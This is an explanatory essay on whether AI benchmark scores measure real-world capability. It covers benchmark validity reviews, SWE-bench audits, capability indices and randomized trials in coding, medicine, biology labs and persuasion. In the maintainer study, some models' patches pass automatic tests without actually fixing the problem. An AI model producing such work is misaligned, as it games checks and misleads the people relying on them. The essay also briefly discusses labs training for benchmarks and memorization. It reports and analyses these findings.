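ARC Prize publishes the exact formula behind its scores, and nobody disputed Astra's 99.9%. Jensen Huang and the foundation still drew opposite conclusions from it. They disagreed about construct validity, in this case whether success at these games measures general intelligence.

Whether a benchmark score is valid evidence depends on the claim it is used to support as well as on the test. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is an example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the ability GSM8K targets (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (answering short word problems) and the score (how many answers exactly match the key). But the score also depends on arithmetic. If a problem takes four calculations and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will solve only about 81% of such problems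 even if its reasoning is perfect. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator for this reason. Bean and colleagues would build the calculator into the benchmark, so that people don't mistake a difference in set-up for a difference in ability.

GSM8K seems generally valid as a measure of how well models do grade-school math, but using the same score to measure logical reasoning would need a clearer argument.

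### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also checked how often benchmark papers make that argument. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered a set of questions about the ability being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims.

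| What the benchmark or its paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or runs a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) covered contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Many papers also used questions from data that was easy to get, which can skew a test in ways that aren't clear from its name. For example, the AIME competition bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large, awkward numbers.

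The missing statistics matter because small differences between models get so much attention. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 60% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 64%. If another model scores 62% on the same tasks, that is weak evidence that it is better, unless the testers compare the two models task by task.

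The review's percentages are approximate because only one expert judged most of the papers. Two experts judged 46 of them, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. Authors can also build a good test and forget to defend it, so the 53.4% doesn't mean that nearly half of benchmarks are invalid. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of those that appear most often in AI announcements.

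Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks. They should define the ability precisely, keep unrelated skills such as formatting from affecting the score, and choose questions that represent the whole range of the task. If they reuse old data, they should explain its weaknesses. They should also check for contamination, report uncertainty, study the errors models make, and justify the link between the benchmark and the ability. Studying errors is a particularly direct check on validity, because if models mostly fail a reasoning test by putting the answer in the wrong format, the test is partly measuring formatting.

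### Audits of SWE-bench

Even a well-designed benchmark can contain broken questions. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of an earlier software-repair benchmark. It withdrew its support 18 months later in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

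That comes to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% of items are invalid. A model that failed only those 82 tasks would score about 84%. A top score of 80.9% could therefore be close to the practical maximum, and forecasters who attributed the slowdown to a limit on AI coding may have mistaken a limit of the test for a limit of the models. OpenAI also concluded that models had trained on some of the problems and solutions. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

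OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that models tended to fail, so it was more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. A lenient test accepts bad patches, which makes models more likely to pass the task.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 (34.1%).

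Some tests required details that the prompt hadn't specified, and some prompts left out requirements or pointed toward the wrong behavior. Any of these faults can cause a good solution to fail. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers identified insufficient checking as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

A simple calculation shows how faults in both directions distort a score. Suppose a share $u$ of tasks reject every solution, a share $v$ accept every solution, and a model solves a share $p$ of the sound tasks. Its score is

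$$(1-u-v)\,p + v .$$

With the engineers' figures, $v$ is 9.4% and $u$ is the other 24.7%. A weak model that solves 10% of the sound tasks would score 16%, and a strong one that solves 90% would score 69%. The faults raise the weak model's score, lower the strong model's, and shrink the gap between them from 80 points to 53.

Under these assumptions a perfect model would score 75.3%, but the best real one scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks that supposedly reject good solutions. It might have guessed an unstated requirement or memorized the original fix, or the engineers might have wrongly faulted some tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives some support for memorization. It reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a note beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score said that labs had seen evidence of memorization.

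OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. According to Ganhotra, it didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark, so outsiders can't remove the broken ones and rescore the models. He proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail showing what reviewers removed, which hidden requirements the tests assume, and how models score on only the cleaner tasks. He would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one, Expert-SWE, without disclosing what was in it or how it was vetted.

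Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its collection of very hard math problems, in June 2026. Scores from before and after such a correction aren't directly comparable, even though the benchmark's name is the same. A forecaster who plots both on one graph may see a jump caused by the new answer key.

### What first place means

Researchers call a system "state of the art" when it beats all earlier ones, which usually means that it has the highest average score. YongKyung Oh of UCLA examined what else that phrase implies in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026). He compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and ran three checks on the winner of each pair:

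- Its average lead should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
- It should win on more than 60% of tasks.
- It should keep its lead unless someone removes more than 20% of the tasks.

Suppose model A beats model B by 20 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of the other nine. A ranks first with an average lead of 1.1 points, but it fails all three checks: it wins on only 10% of the tasks, its lead is about 0.17 standard deviations of the per-task differences, and removing the task it wins reverses the result.

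Oh found that the winner failed at least one check in about 52% of comparisons across all ten leaderboards. The rate varied a lot by field. It was 75% on one leaderboard for time-series forecasting, but 39% on HELM MMLU and 44% on LiveBench, the two leaderboards for language models. Within HELM MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, which are the ones companies promote. The failure rate there was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

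Failing a check doesn't mean the winner is worse. A customer who needs a model for many different tasks may reasonably choose the one with the best average, while one who wants a chemistry tutor should look at the chemistry score. Oh objects to the wording and suggests "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all the evidence shows.

### The case for a general factor

Many of these problems with individual scores matter less in a combined score from dozens of benchmarks. One test may have a bad answer key and another may be contaminated, but if the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out. The strongest statistical evidence for general ability comes from these combined scores.

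*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) summarizes several such studies. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks across 29 models. In the Ilić and Gignac study that Reynolds cites, the average was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Ruan and colleagues found that one dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation across 77 models.

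These correlations could easily have been much lower. Developers might have produced models that were brilliant at law and useless at math, or the reverse, but mostly they didn't. Someone who dismisses a new model's high score as an artifact of one benchmark should therefore check whether the model also did well on other benchmarks.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this pattern into a single number. It is the scale that Gringras and Salahshoor used to measure how far papers lag behind the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work.

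They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only a few of the tests, so a plain average would have rewarded those that took easy ones. The method instead estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. It predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

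where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ controls how steeply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed them using an old benchmark called WinoGrande. On their scale GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the ECI rescales such numbers to make them easier to read.

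Here is how the method predicts a score on a test that a model hasn't taken, with invented benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Difficulty $D$ | Slope $\alpha$ | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2 | 73% |
| B | 2.5 | 2 | 27% |
| C | 2.2 | 3 | not yet tested |

A score of 73% on benchmark A means that $\alpha(C-D)$ is about 1, so $2(C-1.5)=1$ and the capability $C$ is 2.0. A score of 27% on benchmark B means that $2(C-2.5)=-1$, which also gives a capability of 2.0. The predicted score on benchmark C is then $\sigma(3 \times (2.0-2.2)) = \sigma(-0.6)$, or about 35%.

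If the model actually scores 60% on C, it is better at that kind of task than its other results suggest, or its developers prepared it for the test. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data named the second dimension of ability "Claudiness", meaning good at coding and poor at vision and math.

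Despite these exceptions, a single capability number predicts benchmark scores surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the same scores helped to fit the curve. Ho and colleagues ran a tougher check using METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled humans. They fitted the relationship between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models and kept the rest for validation. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

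The choice of benchmarks still affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count nearly twice, even though no model had answered any new questions. However, when Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped some of the benchmarks at random, their median estimate of yearly progress barely changed, at 0.54 units compared with 0.55 for the full set.

### A test for gaming

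Companies could also inflate the index by training for famous benchmarks or reporting only their best results. To check, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks they called "optimized-for", meaning that at least one major lab had publicly reported a score on each, with ten on which no lab had. If companies were inflating the index in these ways, models should look more capable on the first group.

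They did, but only by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the average rate. Ho and colleagues then divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance alone produced a gap that large. The average p-value was 0.22, so the gap wasn't statistically significant.

This is good evidence that gaming doesn't explain most of the progress since GPT-4. It is weaker evidence against gaming in general, because 19 benchmarks are too few to detect a small effect reliably. Reporting a score is also a crude sign of optimization, since a lab can report a test it never trained for. The comparison averages over all models, so it could miss one company that cheated. *The Price of Intelligence* used a different test, based on release dates, and found suspect benchmarks.

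This test would also fail to detect gaming that raised scores equally in both groups. If developers train models on thousands of short questions with checkable answers, the models may improve at every benchmark in that style, including those that no lab reports. The index would count this improvement as general capability.

### Is the common factor just model size?

Bigger language models do better on almost everything, so Kearns suspected that a factor that looks like general ability might only reflect model size. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary among children of different ages because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

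Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. A standard analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, and model size accounted for about 47% of the differences in that factor. He then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence scores along an S-shaped curve. With this method, he found two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one with 14%, instead of a single dominant factor. He concluded that model size had created the illusion of a general factor.

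His results don't support such a strong conclusion. He ran a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When he removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Something else the tests have in common, perhaps the quality of the training data, must account for the remaining correlation.

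Kearns also used each model's results on 18 groups of questions to predict its score on the remaining one. His method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. Its lead over theirs wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single group of questions, the kind of fragile lead that Oh warns about. But both methods did far better than size alone, so past scores contain information about new tests that size doesn't.

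Kearns's most useful contribution is a standard for deciding whether tests measure the ability they are named for. If two tests both measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more with each other than with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If all the tests correlate equally with one another, the data support a general ability to do well on benchmarks but give no reason to say that the mathematics tests measure a separate mathematical ability.

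### From benchmarks to other work

A common factor reflects everything that existing benchmarks share, which is much more than the need for intelligence. Someone has already defined the problem, gathered the necessary information and decided what counts as a correct answer. A consultant whose client doesn't know what they want has to do much of that preparation before any answer can be checked. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which requires a correct answer set in advance.

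Suppose success at some job, $W$, depends on the common factor $g$ and on another ability $h$ that no benchmark tests, such as noticing that the client has asked for the wrong thing:

$$W = a\,g + b\,h .$$

Benchmark scores can estimate $g$ very precisely, but they contain no information about $h$ or $a$, where $a$ determines how much the job benefits when $g$ rises. Even a thousand more benchmarks of the same type would not reduce the uncertainty about $a$.

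The same argument rules out assuming that $a$ is zero. Much paid work involves reading, calculating and writing code, so a model that improves at all of these will probably improve at the job too. The link between the index and METR's time horizons is some evidence for this, because METR's tasks can take people hours, but they are still software tasks prepared as tests. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and are far from covering all economically useful tasks. Estimating $a$ for a particular job requires measuring how well models at several levels of capability do that job.

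## Expert review and randomized trials

The people who run a software project can say directly whether they would use an AI's patch. In March 2026, METR asked some of them to judge patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified, to find out how reliably the benchmark's automatic tests indicate real usefulness.

### Maintainers judge the patches

METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, which are three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents and 47 written by human developers, without knowing which were which. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave the main reason.

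The human patches served as a check on the maintainers. All 47 had already gone into the projects years earlier, yet the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them the second time. If they turn down a third of patches that are known to be good enough, some of their rejections of AI patches must also come down to taste or to changed standards. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

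$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of issues with an accepted patch}}{0.68}.$$

If the maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 17 and 30 points. METR also counted nearly every patch that failed the automatic tests as one the maintainers would reject. It checked this on 27 issues and found one where a good patch had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit suggests such cases are more common, in which case the real gap is somewhat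 smaller, though still very unlikely to be zero.

Fussiness about details doesn't explain the gap either. The maintainers estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and rated 85% of the human patches at least four-fifths of the way there. When METR counted every patch that met this lower standard as a success, the models' success rate was still only about half their rate on the automatic tests.

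Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem even though they had passed the tests. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. Their remaining complaints about Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more often about code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models by the maintainers' standards.

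METR doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit, since the agents had only one attempt and no feedback. All five models are also old now. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both numbers are rough, because METR had to extrapolate beyond the lengths of most tasks in the benchmark. METR's co-author Joel Becker expects gaps like this to close quickly, because if capability doubles every three to six months, even a tenfold gap doesn't last long. At that rate, a sixfold gap is about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months.

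He is right that a later model would then satisfy the maintainers on 50-minute tasks. But its test score would have risen too, so a forecaster who relied on the tests would still be about six times too optimistic. The gap closes only if models improve faster by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. METR found weak evidence of the opposite, which mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

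### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

A patch that needs fixing can still save a developer time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which had over a million lines of code.

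Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that issue. If they could, they were free to use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't make them look productive just by producing more code. The effect is

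$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1,$$

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

| Estimate | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before starting | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown could have been tiny, but the interval excludes every estimate the forecasters and developers gave. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at estimating in general. They misjudged the effect of AI specifically, even after a good deal of practice with it.

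METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust summary than "AI slows down developers". This is right, because whether AI slows developers down depends on the developers, the projects and the tools. That people misjudge the speedup is a reason to distrust any survey in which they say how much time AI saves them, whichever tools they use.

To study why the developers slowed down, Becker and colleagues labeled their activity in screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Becker and colleagues considered 21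 possible causes and found support for five, but they call this analysis speculative because they had too little data to test so many.

Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, but the experienced Cursor users slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The developers also timed themselves and knew when they were using AI, although it's hard to see why that would bias them toward a slowdown when they believed AI made them faster.

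The choice of setting matters more. A developer who has spent five years on a project has little to learn from an assistant unfamiliar with it. Two earlier studies of AI coding tools found speedups of 21% and 56% on artificial tasks, in one case writing a very basic web server, a kind of program that appears many times in AI models' training data. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

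### Why the follow-up broke down

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval for the change: −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR says the data are only very weak evidence about the size of the effect.

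The study ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

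Withholding tasks like these makes AI look less useful. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, or by 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured reduction is only 14%, from 70 hours to 60.

METR thinks its estimates of how much AI speeds developers up are probably too low, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside re-analysis, produced estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. Its author reached 20% overall by deliberately choosing assumptions that favored AI, and doesn't present that as a best guess.

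Still citing the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI repeats the mistake of the researchers who kept citing the 2017 reading-comprehension result. But the developers' reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove a large speedup either. In the first trial, they believed AI was saving them time even though it slowed them down, and some said it made the work less effortful, which could make them want it even without a speedup.

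### Patients with a chatbot

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a trial of medical chatbots published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that doctors wrote scenarios about people with symptoms. Members of the public then had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

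There were 1,298 participants and ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) explains that the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. The Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026) gives these results:

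| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models nearly always recognized the condition on their own, but most of that ability was lost once a person was involved. They were mediocre at recommending what to do next even when they had all the facts, so better communication alone wouldn't have fixed the advice.

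When the researchers examined about 30 of the conversations in detail, they found that people often left out important information. Wording also mattered. Two participants described the same bleeding on the brain, but the chatbot correctly sent the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to hospital and told the one who called the headache "terrible" to lie down in a dark room. The researchers' article *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, published by Gavi, explains that the chatbots frequently mentioned the right diagnosis, but participants didn't always notice or remember it.

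Losses like these add up quickly. If people told the chatbot enough in 60% of cases and picked out the right answer in 60% of those, only 36% of the model's ability would reach the final answer, which is about what the trial found. (The real split between the two kinds of loss is unknown, and some participants would have guessed the condition without help.)

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) blames a "preformulation gap". Benchmark questions present cases already put into medical terms, whereas patients arrive with vague complaints. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that asked good questions before answering might therefore draw out much of what the participants failed to mention.

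That is one reason the trial provides little evidence about the best current systems. All three models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) still called them "frontier" models in July 2026, and Reuters' *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice* (2026) used "AI" in its headline, the kind of wording that Gringras and Salahshoor counted in research papers. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, said that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". She may be right, but the trial didn't compare chatbots with physicians.

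The participants were also pretending to be ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario contains and has a stronger reason to describe it carefully, but may also be frightened or confused. The trial can't show which of these matters more. Its result about testing should still apply to models newer than the three it studied. If a new model gets 99% of written cases right, that is not yet evidence that patients will do better with it.

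### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models do very well on tests of laboratory knowledge, and governments and AI companies worry that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to complete tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received only safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. Of these participants, 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block such questions.

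The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. Both rates were well below what the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, which was about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. After the fact, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are compatible with some harm and with AI more than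 doubling the chance of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A trained biologist might have caught these errors, but a novice couldn't. Many laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

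People who used the models more didn't do better on the cell task, so low use probably doesn't explain the result, but a lack of skill in using them might. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work to the model, and four hours of training may not have been enough to learn how to get good answers.

The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. Saying that AI doesn't help novices in the lab would overstate the findings, even for the models they tested. The results do show that in mid-2025, using models with high scores on biology benchmarks didn't make most beginners competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

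### Persuasion that reached people's wallets

The most successful of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who each chatted by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of GPT-4o.

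In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. The AI beat them by 4.6 points.

The AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching. Across groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI did out-persuade experts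 in these chats, but that doesn't mean it had better arguments or a deeper understanding of people.

A shift on a rating scale is still a kind of test score, and earlier research had found that an AI's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behavior. The last experiment therefore measured donations. Participants had a £1 bonus and chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of the bonus to that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

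Hackenburg and colleagues summarize this as "more than 3x more effective". The difference of 14.7 pence is estimated fairly precisely (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference is held at 14.7 pence, the ratio is between about 2 and 11.

The canvassers may also have been at a disadvantage because they had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't start writing until the other person had replied. Fundraisers might do better in person than the AI did in text. Giving away part of a £1 bonus from a study is also much easier than signing up for a monthly donation.

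The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who had discussed policies, a median of ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the charity experiment got another £1 about four and a half months after their chat, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

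This study is better evidence about current systems than the other four, partly because it tested newer models and partly because it reported a success. Later models are unlikely to have lost the ability, although their developers could train them not to use it. The failures reported in the other studies may already be out of date.

### What the model needed from people

Claude persuaded donors using a prompt that researchers wrote based on earlier work about what makes people give. The donors didn't need to know what to ask or put the AI's advice into practice, and the outcome was whatever they decided.

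The patients had to work out which symptoms mattered and which part of the answer to believe. The laboratory novices also had to judge what mattered and what to believe, and then carry out the instructions by hand. The developers could tell good code from bad, but checking and fixing the model's code took up the time they had hoped to save. In the maintainer study, the agents worked without a human user, but a good patch had to meet standards that the automatic tests didn't check, and the agents got no feedback on their first attempt.

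In each of these four cases, the model's test provided something that people had to supply in practice. This suggests a way to judge a new benchmark result before anyone has run a trial. If the test gives the model a complete description of the problem and a real user won't, or if the user can't recognize a wrong answer, the score probably overstates what the user will get. The score is a better guide when the model can collect the information and finish the job by itself.

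Five studies can't establish this as a rule, because they also differ in other ways. The persuasion study used the newest models and tested whether AI could replace a person, while the trials with patients, novices and developers tested whether AI could help one. A version of GPT-4o appears in both the medical trial and the persuasion study, which suggests that the models' age isn't the whole explanation, but the main persuasion results pool it with stronger models. Repeating the medical trial with newer chatbots would be more informative. If people still failed to get the right diagnosis from a much better model, the way they communicate with it would be the most likely cause. The Oxford team plans further studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

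## Long work-like tasks and records of actual use

Some tests released since 2025 make the model find the facts it needs instead of including them in the question. In a finance task from GDPx, one of the newest of these tests, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. Under30CEO reported that the model has to find the relevant figures among roughly 2,000 files, much as a junior associate would.

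These tasks also take many more steps than an exam question, so misreading a figure early on can spoil the later work that depends on it. Graders have to decide whether the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a video, is good enough to use.

Real assignments are also often vague, but the new tests capture this less well. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of them and finds that in each one the model gets a single fixed set of instructions and submits its work once, so it can't ask the client what they meant.

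### Best scores from 3% to 74%

| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 assignments from 44 occupations | Experts find the work at least as good as a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Experts find the work at least as good as the freelancer's | 4% (February 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from four office projects | The work meets every requirement on a checklist | 3% (June 2026) |
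| GDPx | Expert work in 11 fields | Varies by field | 12% (November 2026) |
| ShellBench | 100 everyday errands | The work meets every requirement on a checklist | 62.5% (November 2026) |

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built GDPval from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote in Excel. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. According to Brand and Burnham, the experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons and called another 14% a tie.

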